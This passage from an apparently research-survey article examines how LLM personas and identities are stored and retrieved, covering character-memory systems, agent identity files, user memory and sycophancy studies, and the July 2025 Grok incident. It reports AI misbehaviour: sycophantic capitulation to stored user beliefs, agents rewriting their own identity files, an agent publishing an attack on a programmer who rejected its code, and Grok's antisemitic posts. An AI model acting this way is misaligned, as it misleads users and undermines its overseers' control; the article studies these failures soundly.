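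At the opposite extreme, NPCEditor gives only answers that writers have approved, so the character never contradicts itself or slips into an assistant's manner. But it can't respond properly to a question that none of the answers fits. This was less of a problem for Blackwell, whose 96 answers covered most of what visitors wanted to know. Earlier research had found that an existing answer was usually very close to the one a human author would have written.

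### What the character has witnessed

A document about a novel contains facts that some of the novel's characters never learn. *ChatHaruhi* handled a simple case of this by treating the hero of a Chinese martial-arts novel as two characters. He is called Qiao Feng until he discovers that he is Khitan, not Han Chinese, and Xiao Feng afterwards.

*Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) applied the idea to every fact in a book. In one example, Sherlock Holmes correctly deduces the background of a messenger who comes to Baker Street. Inspector Lestrade was not in the room, so a chatbot playing Lestrade should not confirm the deduction. Plain RAG cannot prevent this mistake because it checks whether a passage is relevant to the question, not whether the character could know it.

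Their system, Reveriemem, keeps three kinds of memory for each character:

- *Scenes.* First-person summaries cover only scenes in which the character was present, and contain only what the character did, felt, perceived or concluded at that point in the story.
- *Facts.* Each fact carries a list of the characters who could know it. A character gets onto the list by taking part in the event, observing it, belonging to an organisation in which the information is public, or sharing the general knowledge of the story's world.
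- *Patterns of behaviour.* These describe how the character acts in a certain kind of situation, such as Lestrade deferring cautiously to Holmes, with excerpts from the book as examples.

When the software plays character c, it searches only the facts that c could know, F_c = {f : c ∈ V(f)}, where V(f) is the list of characters who could know fact f. It first retrieves relevant scenes, then looks for facts that fill the gaps, and then writes the reply in the pattern that suits the situation. If the permitted memories contain no answer, the prompt instructs the model to admit that in the character's voice.

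Tang and colleagues tested this with 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them, and the correct choice for the other 1,944 was to decline. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the scores on these two sets, weighted by the number of questions, so it falls sharply if either score is low. Plain RAG scored 0.638 on the first set and 0.100 on the second, which gives a combined score of about 0.19.

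| Method | Correct when the character could know | Declined when the character could not | Combined score |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| No retrieval | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| Plain RAG | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| Reveriemem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3% |
| Reveriemem without the limits on facts | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| Reveriemem with random limits | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6% |

Retrieval made the characters better informed but much less likely to admit ignorance. With plain RAG, they declined only a tenth of the questions they should have, compared with over a third when the model had no documents. A relevant passage in the prompt apparently encourages the model to answer. The systems in the last two rows use the same facts as the full system, so the gain depends on assigning each fact to the right characters.

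The test gives Reveriemem an advantage because the lists used to limit which facts the software may retrieve are also used to decide which questions a character should decline. The researchers checked these lists against the novels by hand, and the other methods had no access to them. The result is good evidence that such limits work when the lists are correct, but weaker evidence about whether software could draw up correct lists for a new book without human help.

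Limiting retrieval also does not change the model's weights, so a model trained on the Sherlock Holmes stories can still reveal the ending, whatever the search returns. The instruction to admit ignorance has to make the model withhold that knowledge, just as Dong and colleagues' weak student had to withhold the correct answer in mathematics.

The patterns of behaviour bear more directly on character. In the opening chapter of the first Holmes novel, Holmes is excited about an experiment when he meets Watson, and moments later he coolly infers that Watson has been in Afghanistan. Prompting the model with "cold and analytical" would lose the excitement. A character can have stable traits without keeping the same tone in every scene, and storing behaviour by situation allows for that. Tang and colleagues also had a language model compare stories written with Reveriemem and with an earlier system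 for novels, BookWorld. Reveriemem won 78.9% of the comparisons on average, but those judgements cover the quality of the writing and the setting as well as fidelity to the character.

### Events and what the character makes of them

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Facts to Insights* that a character's memory should contain interpretations, because two people can remember the same event differently. In their example, a user tells a chatbot playing a psychologist about gaming late at night. An ordinary memory system stores "late-night gaming". When the user later complains of tiredness, the chatbot retrieves this neutral fact and gives generic advice to rest more. A psychologist might have noted signs of behavioural fatigue when the user first mentioned gaming, and would then respond more specifically.

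The DualMem system processes a conversation in pieces. A language model first records the facts in each piece. It then reads them together with the persona and earlier memories, and writes down what the character would conclude. The system links each of these insights to the facts behind it, so retrieving an insight also retrieves its facts.

The researchers tested DualMem on conversations of about 32,000 tokens, with questions that require a character's point of view. One persona is an advocate of fairness within families. The conversation mentions at different points that the user works late to pay for tuition and that the family gives assets to a sibling. When the user asks "Why am I so exhausted?", the expected answer is that the overtime is paying for the sibling's luxury. A search for passages about exhaustion might find the late nights but miss the gifts to the sibling, which seem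 unrelated without the advocate's view of families. Amadeus is meant to solve this problem when the question arrives, whereas DualMem is meant to solve it earlier, when it stores the memory.

For each question, the researchers measured how much of the relevant material was among the ten retrieved entries. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mem0, an existing memory system, scored 0.74 for facts and 0.36 for insights, while the best version of DualMem scored 0.77 and 0.73. Mem0 therefore found the facts nearly as well and mainly lacked the interpretation. It used a 685-billion-parameter model to write its memories, while DualMem used one with 4 billion.

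However, that small model was trained on the same kind of data used to test it. A language model had generated the personas, insights and conversations, and the researchers trained DualMem on one part of the collection and tested it on another. The existing systems received no such training and were not designed to store a character's opinions. Zhang and colleagues also report better role-playing overall, as judged by GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had also supplied the reward during training, although the researchers checked its ratings against those of other models and of people.

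DualMem is only partly a prompting method, since training changed the weights of the model that writes the memories. The model that plays the character still gets its persona entirely from text. This setup could suit a developer who can't retrain a commercial model but can train a small one to prepare its prompts.

An interpretation can also be wrong. The user with the favoured sibling may be exhausted because of a new baby. Zhang and colleagues included training examples with too little evidence for an insight, where the correct output was none. The linked facts can also help the model detect a mistake. But DualMem adds new entries without removing old ones. If the gamer later explains that the late nights were for a single tournament with friends in another time zone, the note about behavioural fatigue stays in memory, and later searches can still retrieve it.

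## Retrieving an agent's identity before each action

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words, and it accumulates a record of what has happened to it. If the software keeps the description of the agent's character in that record, recent events can displace the description from the prompt.

### One memory for everything

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, O'Brien and colleagues populated a simulated town with 25 agents run by GPT-3.5. Each agent began with a one-paragraph description. John Lin's describes a pharmacist who loves to help people and lives with his wife and son. The software split each description at its semicolons and stored each piece as a memory, in the same list where it later recorded events such as "The refrigerator is empty".

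Before an agent acts, the software scores its memories and puts the best ones into the prompt:

score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved it. A language model rates the memory's importance from 1 to 10 (cleaning a room got 2, asking someone on a date 8). Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. The software then rescales each score to a range of 0 to 1.

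The rescaling puts old memories at a disadvantage. Suppose the software has not retrieved the memory of John's love of helping people for two days. That memory's raw recency is 0.995⁴⁸, or about 0.79, compared with 1 for a memory from a moment ago. If these are the lowest and highest values, rescaling turns them into 0 and 1, and the older memory has to make up a full point on importance and relevance. Since only retrieval resets a memory's recency, a trait that drops out of the prompt also becomes harder to retrieve.

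Two or three times a day, the agents also drew general conclusions from their memories, for example that a student was dedicated to his research. These reflections can reintroduce a trait, but they are stored in the same list as other memories and retrieved by the same criteria. The researchers expected an agent's behaviour to evolve as its records accumulated.

An agent's identity sometimes evolved in an unwanted direction. Isabella, who works in the café, was planning a Valentine's Day party, and other agents suggested additions such as a Shakespeare reading. The ideas didn't suit her character, yet she rarely said no, and she later claimed to be very interested in literature. The researchers suspected that instruction tuning, a part of post-training, had made the agents too cooperative. If so, storing Isabella's identity more carefully would solve only part of the problem, because the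 default persona would still tend to agree.

### From observation to action

Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025), in *ID-RAG*, move the agent's identity out of the common memory and into a knowledge graph of beliefs, values, traits, preferences and goals. One of their agents is Bob, a candidate for mayor, whose graph contains the triplet (Bob, values, Modernization). If a voter asked him about pollution, the process would run as follows:

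1. *Observe.* The agent receives the question.
2. *Recall events.* The software searches the ordinary memory for related experiences.
3. *Combine.* The question and the memories together form the working memory.
4. *Form an identity query.* A language model reads the working memory and lists the kinds of relation to look up. When the subject is pollution, its instructions give priority to values and beliefs.
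5. *Search the graph.* The search returns (Bob, values, Modernization) and other matching triplets.
6. *Add the result.* A template turns the triplet into the sentence "Bob values Modernization", and the software appends it to the working memory.
7. *Act.* The model writes Bob's next action.
8. *Update the identity.* The software can add new beliefs or experiences to the graph.

An ordinary generative agent's action is Π(WM), where Π is the language model and WM is the working memory. With ID-RAG, the action becomes Π(WM ⊕ K), where K is the retrieved identity text and ⊕ means adding it to the prompt.

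The version that Platnick and colleagues tested left out the last step, so the identities never changed. It also searched by the names of relations, such as "values" or "believes", instead of comparing embeddings. The researchers wrote the rules for choosing relations with this election in mind, including one that always looks up the candidate's profession and politics, so a different setting would need different rules.

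### The Riverbend election

The experiment simulates election day in a fictional town called Riverbend, using Concordia, Google DeepMind's software for such simulations. Alice wants to preserve the town's heritage, and Bob wants to replace old infrastructure with new technology. The other three agents are two voters and an agent that spreads disinformation about Alice. Each simulation lasts seven one-hour steps.

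Platnick and colleagues wrote the candidates' identities by hand. Alice's graph has 17 nodes and 16 connections, and Bob's has 16 nodes and 15 connections. They compared three conditions:

- *Baseline.* At every step, the model works out who the candidate is from the general memory.
- *Full identity.* The software inserts the candidate's entire description.
- *Retrieved identity.* The software follows the ID-RAG steps above.

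They ran each condition four times with each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. All candidates began with life memories that GPT-4.1 had invented from their descriptions. The baseline agents therefore had some information about their identities, and one baseline summary correctly describes Bob as analytical and committed to innovation.

After every step, each candidate answered 20 questions about itself, such as its profession and its view of old infrastructure. Its identity recall score is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of its answers and the correct answers. The baseline averaged about 0.56 with GPT-4o, 0.53 with GPT-4o mini and 0.51 with Qwen, and the scores for both GPT models tended to decline over the day. With GPT-4o mini at step seven, retrieval raised Alice's score from 0.51 to 0.58 and Bob's from 0.52 to 0.60.

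These gains are hard to interpret. One question asks for the candidate's years of experience, which an agent can forget without acting out of character. Cosine similarity also rewards answers for being on the right topic, even if they are wrong. If Bob, who values modernisation over sustainability, claimed the opposite, his answer would contain nearly the same words as the correct one and would probably score well. The agents in the retrieval condition could also search their graphs again during the quiz, so their scores partly measure how well the search finds an answer, even one the agent didn't have when it last acted.

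*Action alignment.* GPT-4.1 rated how well each action matched the candidate's full identity on a scale from 1 to 10. With both OpenAI models, retrieval improved Alice's ratings and full insertion improved them more. For Bob, Platnick and colleagues report that full insertion improved the ratings, starting after step two with GPT-4o and after step four with GPT-4o mini.

Bob's ratings were generally lower than Alice's. Platnick and colleagues attribute this partly to the election's focus on the environment, which Bob's identity ranks below modernisation. A candidate with firm views would argue for them whatever the election's focus, so Bob's case is the more informative test of whether a trait shows in an agent's choices. Qwen's ratings stayed close to 9 in every condition because its agents kept repeating the same conversations, so a high rating can mean that an agent did very little.

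*Time.* The agents, particularly in the baseline, tended to get stuck in circular conversations, which lengthened the simulations. The table gives average times in minutes. The last two figures for GPT-4o are calculated from the reported reductions of 19% and 41%.

| Model | Baseline | Retrieved identity | Full identity |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GPT-4o | 127 | about 103 | about 75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 524 | 218 | 409 |

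Qwen took 120 minutes in the baseline, and the conditions ranked in the same order as with GPT-4o. But with GPT-4o mini, inserting the full identity was much slower than retrieving part of it. Platnick and colleagues suggest that a large, unfiltered identity may overwhelm a weaker model.

But Bob's full identity is only about 170 words long, and GPT-4o mini can take in 128,000 tokens. Chance is a plausible alternative explanation with so few runs. The two averages differ by 191 minutes, or 764 minutes over four runs, and one or two simulations stuck in long loops could account for that.

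### When to retrieve a persona that fits on a page

ID-RAG combines two changes, which the three conditions distinguish. Full insertion and retrieval both keep the identity separate from the stream of events, but only retrieval selects parts of the identity. Keeping it separate seems to account for most of the benefit. For GPT-4o, inserting the whole description generally worked better than retrieving parts, and Platnick and colleagues treat full insertion as the upper bound for small identities.

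Storing the description as a graph also adds little at this size. If every triplet is about Bob, the graph is just a list of facts about him. It can even lose information: Bob's written description ranks modernisation above environmental sustainability, but the triplet (Bob, values, Modernization) leaves out that ranking, which he would need when choosing between building a transit line and preserving a wetland.

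Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, give a more general argument against splitting an identity. Let p and q be two parts of it, and let ◇ mean that something is active at one or more steps within a certain period. Then

◇(p ∧ q) implies ◇p ∧ ◇q, but ◇p ∧ ◇q does not imply ◇(p ∧ q)

An agent's prompt might contain its name at one step, its role at the next, and its duty to protect privacy at a third. If asked about each at the right step, the agent would answer correctly all three times, but it would never make a decision with all three facts in its prompt. The quiz in the Riverbend experiment could miss this problem because the agents could search separately for each answer.

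Inserting the whole identity before every action rules out this fault, but the model may still ignore the text, since personas in ordinary chat fade even while their descriptions stay in the prompt. Perrier and Bennett's argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often split identities cause bad decisions.

A developer should normally put all of a one-page persona in the prompt. This adds a few hundred tokens per action, whereas ID-RAG makes an extra language model call to form the query. Retrieval becomes useful when the identity is much larger. Platnick and colleagues eventually want to build graphs from the digital traces of real people and organisations, which could easily become too large for a prompt. Even then, a developer could keep a few core values in every prompt and retrieve only the details.

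### Identity files

Agent developers have largely adopted this division. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that keep running between conversations, stores the persona in a text file, SOUL.md, and lasting memories in MEMORY.md. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the software inserts these files on every turn and cuts each off at 20,000 characters by default, enough for over 3,000 words.

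*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) describes a similar system, soul.py, whose first version inserted the whole identity file and memory log. The log kept growing, so the next version searched it and inserted only the relevant entries. A later version also summarises the whole log to answer questions that no small set of passages can answer, such as what patterns run through all past conversations. The paper presents a design and a theory but does not test whether the agent's character lasts.

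*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a file changes an agent. The researchers ran OpenClaw agents for about 400 sessions each over a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. The five agents below all used Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in SOUL.md.

| Persona in SOUL.md | Words per message | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities joined in |
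| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Oracle | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Explainer | 261 | 11 | 9 |
| Contrarian | 122 | 33 | 7 |
| Mirror | 84 | 8 | 4 |
| Default | 92 | 11 | 8 |

The file had a large effect on style. It may have affected choices too, since Contrarian favoured communities about philosophy and AI, where there was more to argue about. But there was only one agent per persona, and nobody tried to talk Contrarian into agreeing. The figures are also averages for the week, which could hide a persona fading over that time. The message that started each session told the agent to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", so the agents received frequent reminders of the kind that Leins and colleagues tested.

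Message length also depends on the model. With the same default file and starting message, GPT-5.4 wrote 96 words per message and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 216.

In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) tested whether a long context weakens an inserted identity. The agent, Ada, receives a card with its values, voice and sample answers in every session. When Tanner filled the context with repeated bureaucratic text, Ada's answers to different questions became less distinct from one another. With varied filler, Tanner detected no change in distinctness up to 150,000 tokens. Length alone may therefore do less harm than the conversations Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied, in which the model also had to complete one task after another. However, Tanner studied only one agent, which had also contributed to the research.

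### Agents that rewrite their identity

A protected identity can still change if the agent can edit it. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md includes an instruction to tell the user if the agent changes the file. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), the agent's identity file describes it as curious and easily bored and ends with an instruction not to modify the file. Wilson and colleagues withheld write permission, which is safer because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

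They cite a case of an agent turning hostile as a reason for this precaution. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a programmer describes rejecting an agent's code and then finding that it had published an attack on him. The attack alone is weak evidence about self-editing, because an agent can write such an article without first editing its persona.

In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can edit their own identities. They placed 25 agents, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5 and with personas ranging from deeply helpful to ruthless, in a simulated world with scarce water. Before every decision, each agent received its original identity, which it could not change, and a current identity, which it could revise after it had accumulated enough important memories. When the researchers lowered the threshold for revision from 150 to 40 importance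 points, the number of agents that revised their identities within 40 steps rose from one to five.

In a separate set of nine longer runs, the agents added 111 moral limits to their identities, 27 of which concerned self-deception. Drusa, one of the ruthless characters, resolved not to use spiritual language to "mask the will to power". Such additions might come from experience in the simulation, from being prompted to compare two versions of itself, or from the model's default persona influencing the edits. Ng and colleagues cannot separate these explanations without a comparison group that has no persona. They also measured what the agents wrote about themselves, so a new moral limit doesn't show that Drusa treated anyone better.

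## Memory of the user and its effect on the assistant's character

Character files and identity files describe the persona that a model should adopt. Chat assistants also store text about the user, and their software adds it to the prompt in much the same way. In the first section's notation, the retrieved passages dₜ then contain the user's job, diet or politics. These notes aren't meant to change the assistant's character, but they may do so because the model writes each reply from the whole prompt.

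### What ChatGPT stores

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT wrote notes only during conversations and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes memories without being told to. The version OpenAI began releasing in June 2026 also revises memories as time passes. After July, the note that the user is going to Singapore becomes a note that the user went there.

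Besides custom instructions, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists these sources, some of which depend on the user's plan and region:

| Source | Contents | How the user can remove it |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Saved memories | Details that the user asked ChatGPT to remember, or that it saved as useful | Delete the memory. Deleting the chat it came from is not enough. |
| Past chats | Whatever ChatGPT currently finds useful in them | Delete the chat, or turn off the use of chat history. OpenAI then schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. |
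| Files and connected apps | For example, documents in the user's library or emails in Gmail | Delete the file or disconnect the app. |

ChatGPT searches the user's history for personal context only when this is likely to improve the answer. A list of sources may then appear below the reply, though it may not show every factor. Users can also read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary leaves out details, so they can't always tell which notes shaped a piece of advice. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a subject without deleting the original source.

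Anthropic's Claude has a similar memory. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude as extracting memories at the end of a session, whereas ChatGPT can do so at each turn. It also cites system prompts that outsiders extracted from the products, which suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually put a fixed set of memories into the prompt at the start of a conversation, whatever the user goes on to ask. That evidence predates OpenAI's June 2026 release, and OpenAI now describes a more selective system.

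### Fit to the user

Most tests of user memory measure how well the memory tailors answers to the user. An early benchmark, LaMP, includes tasks such as writing a headline for a particular journalist's article. The system retrieves examples from the journalist's earlier work, and the score depends on how closely its headline matches the one the journalist wrote. In 2024 Salemi and Zamani compared retrieval to fine-tuning a small set of extra weights for each user, and retrieval improved the results more.

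OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. *ChatGPT can now remember better* (Arora, 2026) reports the company's own scores for the 2026 system. The score for factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, for following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and for time-sensitive questions from 52.2% to 75.1%. Pulipaka and colleagues' independent test has 100 questions that require the model to use stored facts about the user. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make full use of the relevant memories on only two.

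So current systems can fit an answer to a user quite well. But an assistant that remembered each user's business plan could get full marks on all these tests even if it told every user that their plan was excellent. The tests do not compare the assistant's honesty or judgement from one user to the next. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025 was partly intended to improve its use of memory.

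### Advice for 38 students

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether a user's history makes models more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, each making 90 requests on average in one continuous conversation. The researchers then gave five models context from these conversations and asked for advice on whether the user was, or would be, in the wrong in ten personal conflicts. In one, an airline cancels a connecting flight in France, and the user goes to a hotel while a friend without a visa has to spend 17 hours in a noisy part of the airport with no seats.

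The conflicts came from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the person asking to be at fault in each case. GPT-4o classified a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any wrongdoing by the user. On a sample of 300 replies, its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

The models answered under four conditions: without context, after unrelated conversations of the same length, after the student's own conversation, and with a memory profile that summarised the student's personality in at most 20 sentences. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without context, followed by the estimated changes in percentage points. Changes marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

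| Model | Without context | Unrelated conversations | Student's own conversation | Memory profile |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1 (n.s.) | +2 (n.s.) | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5 (n.s.) | +3 (n.s.) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6 (n.s.) |

Gemini found no fault with the user in fewer than a third of its replies when it had no context, but in roughly three quarters when it had a profile. GPT 5.1 hardly changed, although a second analysis that combined all the conditions showed a significant 6-point increase with a profile.

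The unrelated conversations contained nothing about the student, yet they made three of the models more agreeable, so some of the effect comes from having any long context. The profile was far shorter than the conversation it summarised, but in three models it had a much larger effect. This may be because it came with instructions to extract the user's key personality traits and use them in the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information about the user. They could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots, so the effect in ChatGPT or Claude could be larger or smaller.

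The changes are more informative than the percentages without context, because ChatGPT had condensed the Reddit posts to about 100 words, which may have removed some details that made the person asking look bad.

Jain and colleagues also measured how closely the models mirrored the students' politics. With and without the student's conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained one policy that the US government could adopt in areas such as immigration and taxes. The student rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their own views. On average, the conversation made no significant difference, but it brought the explanations closer to the student's views when the model could infer those views accurately. Compared with no inference, a very accurate inference was associated with an increase of about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

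A model can mirror someone's politics without flattering them. One sample explanation about election integrity proposed photo identification for voters, and another proposed paper ballots. Both were polite and informative, and a student who saw only one would have little reason to suspect that the choice of example depended on earlier chats.

The increase in agreement, by contrast, did not depend significantly on the students' gender or politics, or on how well the model understood their personality. With only 38 students, the study could easily have missed moderate differences. Models were clearly less candid with a profile than without one, but the study does not establish that they were more candid with some students than with others.

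### What a stored note leaves out

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) is about sycophancy towards an opinion that the user stated in an earlier conversation and the software retrieves for a new task. The user may have forgotten stating it.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, traced part of the problem to the way software writes memories. They took 598 questions about science, medicine and morality and had a language model play a user who talked to an assistant while holding a mistaken view. They then put the original question to a model. In one condition the prompt contained the whole conversation, and in others it contained only the notes that a commercial memory system (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had made from it. Their measure of sycophancy is

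P(y = b | y₀ = correct)

where y₀ is the model's answer without any context, y is its answer with the conversation or the notes, and b is the wrong answer that the user's view supports. In other words, it is the share of initially correct answers that switch to the user's mistake.

For GPT-5.2, the results were:

| Context | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
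| Notes by Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes by MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes by Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On moral questions, Mem0's notes averaged only 47 tokens but lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 95% to 56%, little better than guessing between two options. With Mem0, Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rose from 1.6% to 40.2%.

Suppose a user argues that worry about a flatmate justifies reading her letters, and the assistant explains why it disagrees. A memory system may store only that the user believes concern justifies reading someone's letters. The prompt for the next conversation then includes the belief but not the objection. Bensal and colleagues found this pattern most clearly with Mem0. Its sycophancy rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's mistake and 42.1% when it had criticised it. Zep's rate was 24.8% after support and 15.7% after criticism, so its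 notes apparently retained some of the criticism. When the user had admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%.

When the model first answered a moral question wrongly and the user had been right, correct notes also led the model to switch to the right answer in 72% to 87% of cases. The model's moral verdicts therefore followed the notes toward both right and wrong answers, which suggests its values may be unstable.

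These tests exaggerate the problem in some ways. Each memory store contained only one conversation, on the exact subject of the question, whereas a real user's notes would mostly be about other things. The model may also have interpreted a note about the user's moral views as a request to answer by the user's standards. The comparison with the whole conversation is still informative, because the same mistaken user appears in both. Bensal and colleagues propose keeping the assistant's side of the conversation or storing a summary of the whole exchange, and report that these changes substantially reduced sycophancy without making recall worse.

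### Changing the tone but not the verdict

Suppose two passengers show Ines, the ship's purser from the first section, the same weak poem. Her notes describe one as a beginner who likes blunt criticism and the other as a man who thinks of himself as a poet. A tactful reader would word the response differently for each but have the same opinion of the poem. If Ines tells the beginner that the rhymes are forced and the poet that his voice is original, both may be pleased with how well she understands them, but her candour now depends on who is asking, even without any pressure from the poet.

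Defenders of personalisation can reply that an assistant's tone may adapt while its values stay fixed. Jain and colleagues take roughly this position. They want models to adapt to a user's self-image and still offer constructive guidance, as a good therapist would.

The evidence that systems achieve this is mixed. GPT-5.1's replies to the students suggest that a model can receive a description of someone's personality without becoming much more agreeable. But its successor, GPT-5.2, gave way on moral questions when the notes contained a belief directly relevant to the answer.

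Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on questions where memory can distort the answer and on questions that require it. In 200 sycophancy questions, which call for an objective answer, the system prompt contains a belief or self-description that might lead the model to agree with the user. Another 200 questions test whether memories from an unrelated part of the user's life distort the answer, and 100 require memory. The table gives the failure rates of four models on all three sets.

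| Model | Gave in to a stored belief | Misused an unrelated memory | Missed a useful memory |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 4% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.5% | 18% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 59.5% | 4% |

The median failure rate on the sycophancy questions was 97.8%. Everyday rates are certainly lower, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a question as failed if one answer in three was bad. The ranking of the models is more useful. The model that best resisted stored beliefs was only moderately good at using helpful memories, and the model that used helpful memories best still gave in to most of the beliefs. Across the 18 models, the two abilities were only weakly related, so tailoring answers to a user does not seem to require giving in to the user's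 beliefs.

Better retrieval alone doesn't solve the problem. One filter included only memories whose cosine similarity to the question was above a minimum. Raising that minimum from 0 to 0.6 reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but increased failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Having a second model select the relevant memories left sycophancy almost unchanged, probably because a user's opinion about a subject is relevant to a question about it. The model has to receive the opinion without treating it as evidence.

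Pulipaka and colleagues used a program to refine, by trial and error, the instructions that tell models how to use memories of the user. The resulting prompt told models to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's beliefs as "factual truth or universal best practices". In tests on five models, no other prompt beat it at both avoiding sycophancy and using helpful memories. A prompt that told models to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary also reduced sycophancy, but it reduced useful personalisation more than the refined prompt did.

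None of these studies rated tone and verdict separately, so none directly tests whether one can adapt while the other stays fixed. An experiment could put the same question q to a model with the memories m₁ and m₂ of two different users, and have people judge the wording and the verdict v independently. The wording could differ, but the verdict should satisfy

P(v | q, m₁) = P(v | q, m₂)

unless one of the memories contains a fact that ought to change the answer. If the traveller in France had an illness that made a night without sleep dangerous, for example, going to the hotel would be easier to defend. The traveller's high opinion of himself should make no difference. Jain and colleagues suggest that a model could make a similar comparison while in use, by checking its reply against one written without the user's context and offering another perspective if it had become too agreeable.

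## Grok in July 2025: instructions and live search in a deployed product

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, changed character twice in about a week because of text that xAI had not planned for. On 8 July, the Grok account on X, Musk's social network, posted antisemitic messages after outdated instructions got into its prompt. The next day xAI released a new model, Grok 4, which searched the web for its own surname and opinions.

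Grok's prompt had already caused trouble twice that year. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone. In May, Grok's account kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to unrelated questions. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt and restored the earlier version. The company also began publishing its prompts on GitHub.

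The published prompts make it possible to date many of July's changes. The table draws on xAI's statements, on reports by PolitiFact and in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), and on the edits listed by Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*

| July 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions |
| :--- | :--- |
| 4–6 | xAI adds lines telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated. |
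| 7–8 | A code update adds outdated instructions to the X account's prompt for 16 hours. |
| 9 | xAI deletes the line about politically incorrect claims from the account's published prompt. |
| 12 | xAI adds a milder version, which permits such claims and "fair and rational criticisms". |
| 13 | A developer's note in Grok 4's prompt announces a fix to the model itself. |
| 15 | xAI tells Grok not to take its opinions or identity from outside sources, and deletes lines that allowed vulgarity and called for dry humour. |

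### Sixteen hours on X

xAI explained the antisemitic posts in a statement on 12 July. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model had started adding old instructions to the account's prompt. xAI switched the account off the following afternoon.

TIME's report *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts* describes the best-known exchange. An apparently fake account with a Jewish surname had posted a cruel message about children who died in floods in Texas. A user asked Grok which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with such posts. Grok named Adolf Hitler and made an antisemitic remark about the surname. When someone pointed out that the account looked fake, Grok replied that it had "jumped the gun".

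To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which of them matter. Willison (2025) reproduces the company's list of the three lines it held responsible:

- The first told Grok to tell it like it is and that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and to reflect them in the reply.
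- The third told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said.

The outdated instructions also told Grok to be extremely sceptical, not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and to hold to its core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality. xAI did not count these among the operative lines, but it deleted the whole set. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* reports that xAI also reorganised the system and reactivated the account on the day it apologised.

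Neumann and colleagues attribute the July posts to "unauthorized changes" to the prompt, but that was xAI's explanation for May. The difference matters for prevention because xAI had promised after May that nobody could modify Grok's prompts without review, while the July instructions came in through a change to other code, which a review of prompt edits could easily miss. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, a congressional task force later asked the company whether its tests before the May and July updates had given any warning.

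### How lines about manner changed what Grok said

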